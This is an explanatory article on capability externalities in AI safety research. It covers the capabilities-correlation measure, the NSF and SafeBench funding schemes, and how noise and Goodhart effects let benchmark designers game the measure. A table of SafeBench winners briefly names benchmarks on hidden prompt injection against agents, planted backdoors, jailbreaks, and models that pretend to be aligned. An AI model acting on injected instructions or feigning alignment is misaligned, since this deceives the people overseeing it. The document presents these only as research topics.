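# Gaming measures of capability externalities in AI safety research and funding

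## What capability externalities are and how they are measured

A capability externality is an increase in general AI capability that AI safety research causes as a side effect. AI safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to do harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because people lose control of them. General capability covers the broad abilities that most other AI research tries to improve, such as reasoning, planning and answering questions correctly. The two aims overlap. For example, training a chatbot to do what its users want often makes it better at their tasks too, because users prefer a more capable assistant.

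Some researchers and funders want safety work to avoid capability externalities, and they have proposed favouring research and benchmarks that show little sign of them. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Applying this preference requires a measure, and once money or publication depends on the measure, people have a reason to game it. Gaming means improving a measured result without improving what the result should reflect. A researcher can do this in good faith by trying several analyses and keeping the most flattering one. There is little direct evidence of deliberate gaming in this area. The concern is based mainly on demonstrations that gaming is possible, and on what happened in other fields when rewards came to depend on a number.

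The general problem is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers use it to control the economy. Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, gave the broader, popular form: "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure".

### Origin of the idea

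The term "capabilities externalities" comes from work on existential risk, the risk of an event that would permanently curtail humanity's potential. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), a guide for researchers who want their work to reduce that risk, uses the term for the gains in general capability that can accompany a gain in safety. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside made the same idea one of three pillars of *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of posts proposing a style of safety research that many more machine-learning researchers could join. Part of their reason for caution was that if safety research also advances capability, recruiting a large community to do it advances capability a great deal.

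Hendrycks and Mazeika explain capability externalities with three models. Starting from model A, a researcher who wants a better score on some safety metric might produce model B, which is safer by that metric and no more capable, or model C, which is both safer and more capable. The extra capability of model C is the externality. They do not regard it as bad in itself, because a more intelligent system can avoid mistakes that a weaker one makes. But it can also do more damage if someone directs it to or if its developers lose control of it, so model C's overall effect on safety is harder to judge than model B's. They add that many other people already work on capability, so a safety researcher contributes most by improving safety beyond what ordinary progress would bring.

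Hendrycks and Mazeika use the example of truthfulness, a safety goal that has three parts. Accuracy is being right about the world. Calibration is having the right amount of confidence, so that answers given with 70% confidence are correct about 70% of the time. Honesty is reporting what the model internally represents as true. Ordinary AI research has always pursued accuracy, and a developer can raise it by training a larger model on more data. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty.

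Two standards have been proposed for capability externalities. The looser one requires a project to improve the balance between safety and capability, which allows some capability gain if the safety gain is larger. The stricter one requires a project to have almost no effect on capability. A project can easily pass one and fail the other, so a claim of "low externality" means little unless the claimant says which standard applies.

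Some researchers argue that certain safety problems can be studied only once systems are more capable, so safety researchers must help build those systems. In the guide, Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected problems are already tractable, and that safety researchers can wait for the rest of the field to supply the capability. That reply depends on which problems researchers could study in 2022, and it is weaker for dangers that appear only in stronger systems. Other teams say they should race ahead of less careful competitors because their own motives are good. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that any team could reliably keep such a lead, and they think the same resources might reduce risk more if they went to safety research.

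### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

The "capability externality" of a piece of research can mean any of three quantities: how strongly a benchmark's scores correlate with capability across models, how much a technique changes a model's capability, or how much a published result speeds up the field.

The correlation is a property of a benchmark. To compute it, researchers run the same safety benchmark on many existing models and check whether the more capable models also get better safety scores. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) proposed the procedure described below. The title refers to presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety, which is easy to do with a benchmark whose scores rise whenever models get more capable. Computing the correlation doesn't require applying a safety technique. The models differ because their developers built them with different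 sizes, data and training.

One way to measure a technique's capability externality is to test a model's capability before and after applying the technique. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend reporting this change alongside the change in the safety metric, using capability tests such as accuracy on ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark, or reward in Atari games. One of their examples is adversarial training, which makes an image classifier harder to fool by training it on deliberately altered pictures. It lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures and raises the cost of training, so its externality is negative on this measure.

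The speed-up of the field is how much sooner more capable systems arrive because a result, dataset or piece of code became public. It depends on what other people do with the publication, and no existing benchmark statistic measures it, although it is the quantity closest to the original worry about risk. The nearest thing to a measure is the X-Risk Sheet, a questionnaire Hendrycks and Mazeika designed for researchers to assess their own papers. Researchers describe one way their work hastens general capabilities and report, often by ticking boxes, whether it helps research on efficiency, scalability, planning and similar goals.

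The completed sheet for Jiminy Cricket shows why the question is worth asking. Jiminy Cricket is a set of 25 text adventure games with moral labels on the actions a player can take, which lets researchers test whether an AI agent behaves decently while it plays. To run their experiments in a reasonable time, its developers modified a popular software library so that GPT-2, an early language model, produced text more efficiently. According to the sheet, this contributed to general capabilities research, but other tools already gave similar speed-ups and the marginal impact was low. Measuring the correlation between game scores and model capability would not have revealed the faster code.

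A technique can improve a safety metric with almost no capability externality even when that metric correlates with capabilities across models. Anomaly detection, the ability to notice inputs unlike anything in the training data, tends to improve along with accuracy across ordinary ImageNet classifiers, yet Hendrycks and Mazeika show that some methods improve detection without substantially raising accuracy. Ren and colleagues make a related point about the Brier score, the average squared gap between a model's predicted probabilities and the actual outcomes. The score may isolate calibration well when comparing calibration techniques on a single model, but across different models it mostly follows accuracy.

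A capabilities correlation does not directly measure how much a benchmark speeds up the field. A team could publish a safety benchmark with a correlation near zero, together with a training trick that every large developer adopts within a month. Another team could publish only a benchmark with a correlation of 0.9, which developers ignore. The first team's publication would have by far the larger externality, despite its benchmark's lower correlation. Ren and colleagues connect correlation and speed-up indirectly. They argue that researchers compete on popular benchmarks, and that if a bigger model is enough to win, the competition rewards building bigger models. The argument is plausible, but they measured only correlations and did not estimate how much any benchmark had sped up capability research.

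### Computing the capabilities correlation

Ren and colleagues begin with a matrix, *B*, whose entry *B*ᵢⱼ is the score of model *i* on capability benchmark *j*. Their main analysis uses 26 chat models, which are language models with extra training in conversation and following instructions. The set of models compared is called the model panel. The 12 benchmarks include MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and Winogrande (sentence puzzles requiring common sense). A separate analysis covers 27 base models, which lack the extra training.

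They then normalise each column by subtracting the column's mean from every score and dividing the result by the column's standard deviation, so each benchmark has mean 0 and variance 1. Without this step, a benchmark with scores from 10 to 90 would count for far more than one with scores from 70 to 80.

The next step is principal component analysis, a method for finding the weighted combination of columns along which the rows differ most. The list of weights, one for each benchmark, is the first principal component, PC₁. Models that do well on one capability benchmark usually do well on the others, so the combination works as an overall grade. A model's capabilities score is the sum of its normalised results, each multiplied by the weight for that benchmark:

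Capabilities scoreᵢ = (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ

This number accounts for 70.8% of the variance in the chat models' results and 78.3% in the base models'. The first component of a 26-by-12 matrix of pure noise would account for roughly a quarter of the variance, so the common factor is real, but it leaves out almost 30% of the variation among the chat models. Among those models, Mixtral 8x22B Instruct has the highest score, at 4.85, and Qwen-1.5 0.5B Chat the lowest, at −7.56. The scores are relative to the panel of models, so Ren and colleagues had to recompute all the scores when they added the closed model GPT-4o in an appendix.

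Finally they run a safety benchmark on the same models and, where necessary, reverse its scale so that a higher number always means safer. For a test of resistance to attacks, for example, they count failed attacks instead of successful ones. The capabilities correlation is the Spearman correlation between the safety scores and the capabilities scores. Spearman's method replaces each score with its rank and asks how well the two rankings agree. With *n* models, no ties, and *d* for the difference between a model's two ranks, the formula is

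ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

The result runs from −1, for exactly opposite rankings, to 1, for identical ones. Here is a made-up panel of five models, with rank 1 for the lowest score in each column:

| Model | Capability rank | Safety rank | *d* | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 4, and *n*(*n*² − 1) is 5 × 24 = 120, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 4)/120 = 0.8. Ren and colleagues would write this as 80%, which is the correlation times 100, not a proportion. Five models are too few to support much of a conclusion. Of the 120 possible safety rankings, eight give a correlation of 0.8 or more, so chance alone would produce one about once in 15 tries.

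Ranks also don't show the size of the differences between scores. The correlation in the example stays at 0.8 whether the safety scores run from 10 to 90 or from 50 to 51. Ren and colleagues therefore also look at the slope, which is how much the safety score rises for a given rise in capability. A benchmark is most useful for safetywashing when the correlation is high and the slope is steep.

### The 40% line

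Ren and colleagues offer two reference points for judging whether a correlation is high or low. Scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests that measure much the same thing, correlate at 81.5%. Among their own capability benchmarks, the average correlation between pairs is 67.5% for chat models, with a standard deviation of 14.3 points. A safety benchmark with a capabilities correlation in that range is hard to distinguish from another capability benchmark. They treat correlations below 40% as low, and a safety benchmark below that threshold is a decorrelated benchmark.

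They do not derive the 40% figure. It is a little under two standard deviations below the average for pairs of capability benchmarks, which makes it a reasonable convention, but there is no meaningful difference between 39% and 41%. By their count, around half of the safety benchmarks they examined track capability closely.

Taken literally, the cutoff has no lower limit, so a strongly negative correlation also counts as low. Ren and colleagues describe a test of sycophancy, the habit of repeating a user's opinions back, as having a low correlation when the figure is −66.8%. Such a benchmark can't be used to pass off capability as safety, because more capable models do worse on it. But its scores are still related to capability, and a reader who sees only the word "low" could think they weren't.

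A low correlation also does not prove that a safety benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues point out. A benchmark that assigned scores at random would have a correlation near zero on a large panel of models. A high correlation can show that a safety benchmark largely measures capabilities, but showing that a benchmark with a low correlation measures safety requires other evidence. This is a question of construct validity, which is whether a test measures the concept it claims to measure.

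### Other versions of the measure

Several groups have computed similar correlations with a different measure of capability, a different type of correlation, or both. Ren and colleagues also report a compute correlation, which replaces the capabilities score with the amount of computation used in training. When developers had not published that amount, Ren and colleagues estimated it as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) times the number of training tokens (the pieces of text the model learned from). They obtained figures for 21 of the 26 chat models.

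*PropensityBench* (2025), a benchmark of whether models tend towards dangerous actions, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and capability and concludes that the two are largely decoupled. It measures capability by a model's rating on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Ren and colleagues had tested the same website, then called Chatbot Arena, as an alignment benchmark and found that it had a 62.1% correlation with their capabilities score. *PropensityBench* also uses the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the scores themselves follow a straight line. One extreme model can shift it far more than it would shift a rank correlation. A Pearson correlation of 0.10 with LMArena ratings is therefore not comparable with a capabilities correlation of 10%, although the two would look equally reassuring in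 an abstract.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, compares safety scores with single capability benchmarks, and the correlations vary considerably with the benchmark chosen. The audit recalculated them nine times, each time leaving out one organisation's models. For balanced accuracy, one way of scoring safety, the correlations ranged from 0.66 to 0.82 with MMLU and from 0.42 to 0.67 with GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Ren and colleagues examined GPQA as a safety benchmark, because its creators had proposed it for research on supervising systems that know more than their supervisors, but decided that it measures capability. The audit also ran its own principal component analysis, with 18 models and five variables. A standard check against random data retained no components, so a small panel may not support a single summary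 score.

The largest recent study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), compares benchmarks in pairs instead of using a summary score. It ran 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks, computed the Spearman correlation for every pair, and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure, such as reasoning, bias or refusal. Benchmarks of the same concept should correlate strongly with each other and less strongly with benchmarks of other concepts. Capability benchmarks often failed the second test. For example, reasoning benchmarks correlated with knowledge benchmarks about as strongly as the benchmarks within each group correlated with each other. This is a problem for measuring reasoning separately, but it is consistent with the assumption behind a single capabilities score.

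Desai and colleagues calculate a relabelling statistic for individual benchmarks that may be mislabelled. They take the benchmark's average correlation with the group it may really belong to and subtract its average correlation with the group it is currently assigned to. A positive value favours the new label. For example, if a supposed bias benchmark correlated at 0.6 on average with reasoning benchmarks and at 0.2 with other bias benchmarks, the statistic would be 0.4. Accuracy on BBQ, a widely used set of questions about social stereotypes, correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The statistic ignores the sign of each correlation, so a benchmark whose scores fall steadily as reasoning improves counts as close to reasoning, whereas under the 40% line it would count as decorrelated. Desai and colleagues calculate their margins of error by resampling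 whole families of models, because models from the same family tend to have similar scores and are not independent observations.

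## Who rewards low capability correlation

At least two schemes have offered money for safety research on condition that it keeps some distance from capability research. The US National Science Foundation's 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, described a $20 million programme, and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, ran SafeBench, a $250,000 prize competition. Both relied on people's judgement. Hendrycks and Mazeika offer researchers a list of questions, and Ren and colleagues recommend reporting the capabilities correlation as a number, but neither ties funding to the result. None of the four sets a numerical threshold for projects or benchmarks. All of them date from 2022 to 2025, and funders often rewrite their calls, so they are weak evidence of what researchers face in late 2026.

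### The National Science Foundation programme

The agency ran the programme with the foundation Good Ventures and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which recommended a $5 million grant towards it. They planned about nine awards a year in 2023 and 2024. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four. This was a lot of money for the field at the time, since one estimate put worldwide spending on AI safety in 2020 at between $10 million and $50 million.

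The one-sentence rule on capability excludes projects that would make systems safer "primarily as a downstream effect" of better results on ordinary performance measures unrelated to safety, such as accuracy on standard tasks. For example, a proposal to train a larger vision model for self-driving cars would be out of scope if the team expected fewer crashes because the model would recognise more objects. A proposal to build a monitor that detects when a car meets conditions unlike its training data would be in scope, even if the monitor also improved recognition a little, because most of the safety benefit would come from the monitoring.

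Telling such cases apart takes judgement, especially before anyone has done the research. The agency required every proposal to contain four sections, covering the system's components, the rationale, the safety plan and the plan for validating it, and said it would return any proposal that lacked one. None of these sections had to include an estimate of the project's effect on capability.

The programme also excluded research on securing AI systems against adversaries, although safety in this area fairly clearly does not rise with capability. Ren and colleagues tested resistance to three kinds of jailbreak, which are inputs designed to get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. They found capabilities correlations from −28.4% to −42.8%. A researcher who chose a topic only for its low correlation could therefore have chosen one that the programme excluded.

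Supporters have read the rule more broadly than its wording allows. *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, which announced the programme on the forum LessWrong, describes research with high capability externalities as explicitly out of scope. A commenter objected that the rule excludes only work that makes a system safer by making it less incompetent on standard metrics. On that reading, the programme might still have funded research that improves a model's situational awareness (its knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in), or tools for understanding models that turn out to help capability research more than safety research.

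The commenter is right about the text. The rule concerns how a project improves safety, while a capability externality is a side effect that can occur however the project does so. A method that greatly improved a model's planning would still qualify if its safety benefit came mainly from something else. Reviewers may have rejected such projects anyway, but this sentence did not require them to.

### SafeBench and its winners

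The SafeBench competition took entries from March 2024 to February 2025, and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences funded the prizes. The Center for AI Safety's announcement, *$250K in Prizes*, lists four categories. Robustness covers reliability under attack or in very unusual situations, and monitoring covers the detection of misuse and unexpected behaviour. Alignment covers building models that represent human values and pursue them safely, and safety applications covers using machine learning to address broader risks.

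The Center for AI Safety required that benchmarks entered in its competition "clearly delineate safety and capabilities", to encourage progress in safety without also encouraging general advances in capability. The phrase could mean that benchmark scores should be statistically separate from general capability, which a low capabilities correlation would help to show, or only that designers should make clear which of the two they are measuring. The announcement did not ask entrants for a correlation, although Ren and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Center, published their method while the competition was still open.

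Nearly a hundred entries came in. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*, the judges considered how clearly each benchmark assessed safety, how much good progress on it would do, and how easy it was to evaluate the measurements. They chose eight winners:

| Benchmark | Prize | What it tests | Mainly a test of ability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | $50,000 | Solving 40 professional-level hacking exercises | Yes |
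| AgentDojo | $50,000 | Resisting malicious instructions hidden in data that an AI agent reads | No |
| BackdoorLLM | $50,000 | Vulnerability to backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model | No |
| CVE-Bench | $20,000 | Exploiting 40 critical real-world flaws in web applications | Yes |
| JailBreakV | $20,000 | Resisting jailbreaks in models that accept images as well as text | No |
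| Poser | $20,000 | Methods for detecting models that only pretend to be aligned | No |
| SAD | $20,000 | Situational awareness, with over 13,000 questions | Yes |
| BioLP-bench | $20,000 | Finding and correcting errors in biological laboratory protocols | Yes |

By this classification, half the winners mainly test what a model can do, and they received $110,000 of the $250,000. Cybench is the clearest case. Its exercises come from "capture the flag" contests, in which hackers break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. A model that is better at reasoning and programming will probably solve more of these exercises.

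Ren and colleagues measured how strongly capability correlates with scores on WMDP, a set of questions about knowledge that could help someone make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. They reversed the scores so that knowing less counted as safer, and found capabilities correlations of −87.5% for biology, −81.1% for chemistry and −86.0% for cybersecurity. Cybench tests hacking in practice rather than knowledge, so the comparison is only an analogy. If Cybench behaves the same way, its scores also correlate strongly with capability.

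The judges should have turned Cybench down if the rule required statistical separation, but they had no reason to if it required clear labelling, since the full title describes a framework for evaluating cybersecurity "capabilities and risks". Cybench would also pass the 40% threshold if its scores were reversed like those of WMDP, because a strongly negative correlation counts as low. Ren and colleagues consider benchmarks of this kind a poor tool for safetywashing.

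The choice of winners therefore suggests that the judges did not require independence from capability. It doesn't suggest that they ignored the rule, because the organisers expected entries about dangerous capabilities from the start and said they would decide case by case whether to publish the data.

The result is harder to reconcile with the rule's purpose. The papers, code and datasets of all eight winners are public, so a developer could use Cybench to build a better hacking agent as well as to measure the danger of an existing one. The newsletter reports only uses for measurement, by the American and British government AI safety institutes and the AI company Anthropic. SafeBench also provides no evidence on whether researchers would game a correlation, because the announced rule did not include one.

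### Questions and recommendations for researchers

The X-Risk Sheet that Hendrycks and Mazeika designed has 15 questions, of which six concern the balance between safety and capability. Two of the six call for written answers: how the work improves safety more than capability, and one way in which it could hasten general capabilities or the onset of existential risk. The other four are tick boxes:

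- whether the work advances tasks that ordinary capability research already covers
- whether it helps with general goals such as prediction, planning or efficiency
- whether general cognitive ability or level of education strongly predicts the skill in humans
- whether it advances safety along with, or as a result of, other capabilities

The box about humans comes closest to a capabilities correlation, although it relies on what psychologists know about people and needs no data on AI models. A separate question, in the sheet's section on long-term impact, is whether an approach trades off strongly against capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika count a strong tradeoff as a weakness too, because developers under competitive pressure may refuse to use such a method unless regulation requires it.

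Under the instructions, no single answer settles whether a piece of work is relevant to reducing existential risk, and there is no total score or pass mark. That leaves much to the discretion of whoever fills in the sheet, as in two examples from Hendrycks and Mazeika, who helped develop both pieces of work. In the sheet for Jiminy Cricket, they left the box for general goals empty despite the faster text-generation code. They did the same for Outlier Exposure, a method for training anomaly detectors, after noting that it might one day help models choose more useful training data. They gave their reasons in the sheets and may well be right, but a reader who counted only ticks would miss both possible externalities.

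Ren and colleagues recommend that new safety evaluations report their capabilities correlation and that researchers design decorrelated benchmarks. They also ask developers not to claim improved safety unless safety has improved more than the gain in capability would explain. They offer their 40% line as a guide to interpreting the correlation and do not propose that funders or journals reject anything above it. At least one later benchmark, PropensityBench, reports a correlation between safety and capability, though with a different method.

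Researchers can follow a recommendation like this at first and later drift away from it. Ren and colleagues describe an early case in image recognition, where researchers studying how well models cope with blurred or otherwise corrupted pictures proposed metrics that controlled for general capability. Later work moved towards tests that correlated more strongly with general capability. No funder demanded the change, and it could have happened without anyone intending it.

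Grants can add a direct motive. Ren and colleagues warn that researchers may describe capability work as safety work to appeal to grantmakers, though they offer this as one explanation of how safetywashing arises and do not document a case. If funders required a capability correlation, such relabelling would be harder, but applicants would also have a specific figure to aim for.

### Whether to reward the criterion at all

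Some people who care about AI safety think funders should give capability externalities little weight. In a forum exchange after the release of ChatGPT, one participant called it a bad idea to avoid all safety work that improves capability, because the field would be giving up realistic approaches to safety in return for small delays in AI adoption. The main examples were robustness and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A supporter of the criterion replied that plenty of research improves safety without raising ordinary accuracy, including most work on adversarial robustness, transparency, anomaly detection and honesty.

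Part of the disagreement was about what counts as capability. The critic argued that companies hesitate to use AI systems that fail unpredictably or state falsehoods with confidence, so robustness or honesty research that works in practice makes AI products more valuable. The supporter treated commercial value as separate and used "general capabilities" to mean broadly useful abilities such as reasoning, planning and prediction. If a funding rule defines capability as commercial value, almost all safety research that companies want to use has an externality. Much more of that research would pass under the supporter's narrower definition, which existing benchmarks also come closer to measuring.

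They also differed over how much capability gain a safety gain can justify. The critic proposed judging work by its safety progress minus its acceleration of AI, with the acceleration multiplied by some rate of exchange, *X*:

Value = safety progress − *X* × acceleration

Suppose a cautious project produces 1 unit of safety and no acceleration, and another project produces 10 units of safety and 1 of acceleration. If a unit of acceleration cancels out *X* units of safety, the cautious project is worth 1 and the other is worth 10 − *X*, so the cautious project is better only if *X* is greater than 9. A rule that allows almost no externality favours the cautious project whatever *X* is.

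The supporter agreed that the goal is to improve the balance between safety and capability, but thought that minimizing externalities is the better rule in practice. Researchers have strong incentives to build more powerful models, and if they are allowed to weigh benefits against harms, they can rationalize almost any project. A strict rule is harder to game this way, provided that someone can measure the externality well enough to enforce it.

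Neither side had a measurement of how much safety research speeds up the field. The critic guessed that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety without worrying about externalities, overall progress would be less than 1% faster. The supporter pointed to InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI's alignment researchers trained with human feedback, and argued that it had led to ChatGPT arriving sooner and drawn billions of dollars into the race to build advanced AI. The critic attributed the excitement about ChatGPT mainly to OpenAI's decision to offer it free to the public.

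Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, defends that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argues that safety researchers who avoid every problem whose solution would make AI useful will lack the engineering experience to put later safety methods into practice. He also thinks RLHF had little effect on profits at the time, because simpler methods worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed it anyway as it became more important.

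*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, from Conjecture, an AI company that works on safety, calls that last kind of reasoning dangerous because markets are not efficient enough to guarantee that somebody else would soon have done the same work. The disagreement is about timing. If a competitor would have published the same method a month later, the externality is a month of progress, which is far less than if nobody would have found it for three years.

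Open Philanthropy did not require a low externality for all of its grants. In November 2023, Cotra (2023) announced two calls for proposals, one for benchmarks of AI agents built on language models and the other for research on the real-world effects of such systems. Both calls excluded projects to build more capable agents, but a good benchmark of agents' abilities can also help developers improve them. Cotra expected some acceleration and considered it harmful in itself, but judged that the benefit of better measurement outweighed that harm. To check that judgement, she asked 47 relatively senior people working full-time on existential risk from AI whether funding the work would do more good than harm. Thirty replied, and 25 of them thought it would, which is a narrow majority of the 47 even if everyone who didn't reply was opposed.

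## Why a rewarded correlation stops being informative

A low capabilities correlation is useful evidence about a safety benchmark as long as nobody gains by producing one. None of the funding schemes described above pays for a low correlation, so nobody has yet observed the effect of doing so. The argument that it would undermine the evidence is theoretical, and draws on statistics and on economic models of how people respond when a reward depends on a measure.

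### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a regulator who cares about a goal but can observe only a metric, and who accepts whatever reaches a threshold on that metric. The paper divides the effects of Goodhart's law into four kinds: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. In the hypothetical cases below, the regulator is a funder, the goal is safety research that really is separate from capability, and the metric is the capabilities correlation, where lower is better.

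Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. A project with an outstanding score is probably both good and lucky, so a funder who picks the best scores selects for luck as well as quality. Suppose the true correlations of a funder's benchmarks average 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.20, and measurement adds errors with a standard deviation of 0.15. If both follow a normal distribution, only 0.20²/(0.20² + 0.15²) = 64% of a benchmark's measured distance from the average is likely to be real. A benchmark that measures 0.30 then has an expected true correlation of 0.60 − 0.64 × 0.30, or about 0.41. It passes the 40% line easily, although its true correlation is probably close to the line or above it.

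Errors can be even larger on small panels. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, the audit of agent-safety benchmarks, one safety score had a correlation with MMLU of 0.85 across the first nine models and 0.16 across 20. The correlation between two safety scores was −0.64 across seven models and 0.02 across 18. A quarter of random seven-model draws from those 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

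Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the metric into a range where it relates to the goal differently. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that underestimates wind speed once the wind exceeds what it was designed for. The capabilities correlation relates to the goal differently below zero, because a strongly negative correlation also indicates a strong connection with capability. A funder who had good results with benchmarks at 0.20 and concluded that lower is always better would rank the WMDP questions on weapons knowledge, whose correlation is negative, ahead of a benchmark at zero.

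Causal Goodhart occurs when the regulator's own action breaks the link between metric and goal, as when someone uses a model of wind speeds to site windmills and then builds so many that they slow the wind. In research, suppose designers who want to test a new kind of behaviour usually choose open-ended questions, so open-ended benchmarks tend to have low correlations and to measure something new. A funder notices this pattern and requires everyone to use open-ended questions. Designers convert their old multiple-choice tests, and the correlations fall because open-ended answers are harder to grade consistently, even though the tests still measure what they did before.

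Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with different goals. In the usual example, which may be a legend, the British authorities in colonial India offered a bounty for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it. A benchmark designer does much the same if, to win a grant, they add badly worded questions until the correlation drops below 0.40.

Regressional, extremal and causal effects can arise from the funder's choices alone, without any dishonesty. Manheim's post *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* treats regressional and extremal effects as mistakes of over-optimisation, and causal effects as mistakes of understanding, which are harder to avoid by being cautious. Adversarial effects don't require anyone to lie either. A designer who sincerely believes that a lower correlation marks a better benchmark will tend to keep the revisions that lower it, and the funder then receives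 the same misleading number as if the designer had cheated.

### Why a low correlation is easy to produce

A researcher who needs a low correlation between two scores can get one from a test that barely works, because noise weakens correlations. Noise usually makes a good result harder to get. A model that answers at random can't top a capability leaderboard, and a high correlation on a large panel requires two scores that share real signal.

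The size of the effect follows from a standard model of measurement. *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error* (Moss, 2019) traces this model to the psychologist Charles Spearman. Let *C* be a model's true capability and *S* its true level of whatever the safety benchmark measures. The tests record *C*′ = *C* + *e* and *S*′ = *S* + *u*, where the noise terms *e* and *u* average zero and are independent of the true values and of each other.

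Independent noise leaves the covariance, the extent to which the two scores vary together, unchanged:

Cov(*C*′, *S*′) = Cov(*C*, *S*)

But it makes each score vary more. Reliability is the share of a score's variance that reflects real differences between models, so *R*_C = Var(*C*)/Var(*C*′), and therefore Var(*C*′) = Var(*C*)/*R*_C. The same holds for *S*. A correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances, which gives

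Corr(*C*′, *S*′) = Cov(*C*, *S*) / √(Var(*C*)/*R*_C × Var(*S*)/*R*_S) = Corr(*C*, *S*) × √(*R*_C × *R*_S)

The observed correlation equals the true correlation times the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. Statisticians call the resulting shrinkage "attenuation".

Suppose a safety benchmark has a true correlation of 0.80 with capability, which would effectively make it a capability test. Suppose also that the capabilities score has no noise (a reliability of 1), while the benchmark has a reliability of 0.25, so three quarters of the variation in its scores is noise. The observed correlation is then 0.80 × √(1 × 0.25) = 0.40. This is the cutoff that Ren and colleagues use, so with slightly more noise the benchmark would count as decorrelated. The table gives the benchmark reliability at which other true correlations produce an observed correlation of 0.40, again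 with a noiseless capabilities score.

| True correlation | Reliability that gives an observed 0.40 |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 0.70 | 0.33 |
| 0.60 | 0.44 |
| 0.50 | 0.64 |

A score's reliability depends partly on how much testing goes into it. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) uses a standard formula in which averaging *K* independent repetitions of a measurement turns a reliability of *R* into *KR*/(1 + (*K* − 1)*R*). Four repetitions would raise 0.25 to 0.57, and the observed correlation in the example would rise from 0.40 to about 0.60. Conversely, a team that cut its testing to a quarter just to save money, with no thought of the funder, could lower a correlation from 0.60 to 0.40.

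The attenuation formula is exact for Pearson correlations and approximate for rank correlations, as *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes. The capabilities correlation is a rank correlation, but the formula's error is small in this example. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a true rank correlation of 0.80 would be reduced to about 0.39.

The assumption of independent noise matters more, because errors shared by two scores can raise their correlation. Li and Ni measured a correlation of 0.28 between the errors in two scores computed from the same training run of an image classifier. Similarly, a model that formats its answers badly could lose marks on both a safety benchmark and a capability benchmark. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same format or task structure sometimes correlate more strongly than benchmarks of the same concept. Sloppy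 testing therefore doesn't always lower a correlation, but noise that affects only the safety benchmark lowers it on average.

A reader can try to undo the attenuation by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, but the reliabilities are themselves estimates, and dividing by a small, uncertain number gives very unstable results. Moss cites a study of schoolchildren's self-image in which two questionnaires had an observed correlation of 0.57 and reliabilities of 0.56 and 0.55. The corrected correlation is 1.03, which is above the maximum possible value of 1. Li and Ni applied the correction to two measures of how hard images are to classify, and in 70 of 100 categories the result had an absolute value above 1. If a safety benchmark is noisy enough, its published scores may not contain enough information to show how closely it tracks capability.

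A low capabilities correlation is also hard to interpret when noise isn't the cause. Desai and colleagues found that safety benchmarks for the same concept often correlate only weakly with one another. The benchmarks may use different but reasonable definitions of the concept, or some may not measure it at all. Two supposed tests of the same safety property could each have a capabilities correlation of 0.20 and still rank the same models differently on safety, so a funder who wanted that property would not know which test to reward.

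### What the reward does to effort

Attenuation explains how a bad benchmark can look good, but whether researchers would put effort into making one look good depends on what else they could do with their time. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) discusses the same problem in the debate about paying teachers according to their pupils' test results. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication to teach the narrow skills in the tests.

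Benchmark designers face a similar choice. A funder can compute a correlation in an afternoon, but can't easily tell whether the questions capture a danger that matters. Let *B*₁ be the value to the funder of one more unit of effort spent on separating the benchmark from capability, and *B*₂ the value of one more unit spent on making it test something important. Suppose each extra unit of the measurable work displaces *d* units of the unmeasurable work. (In the original model, *d* is a ratio of second derivatives of the worker's cost of effort.) If the funder can measure the separation work without error, and the designer does some of both kinds of work, the best rate of reward is

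α = *B*₁ − *d* × *B*₂

With *B*₁ = 1 and *B*₂ = 2, the best reward rate is 0.5 when *d* is 0.25 and zero when *d* is 0.5. In both cases the measure is perfect and separation is still worth having. The rate is low only because rewarding separation draws effort away from something the funder values more. If the two kinds of work help each other, *d* is negative and the rate should be higher than *B*₁. That could happen if working on separation makes designers think harder about what their benchmark measures.

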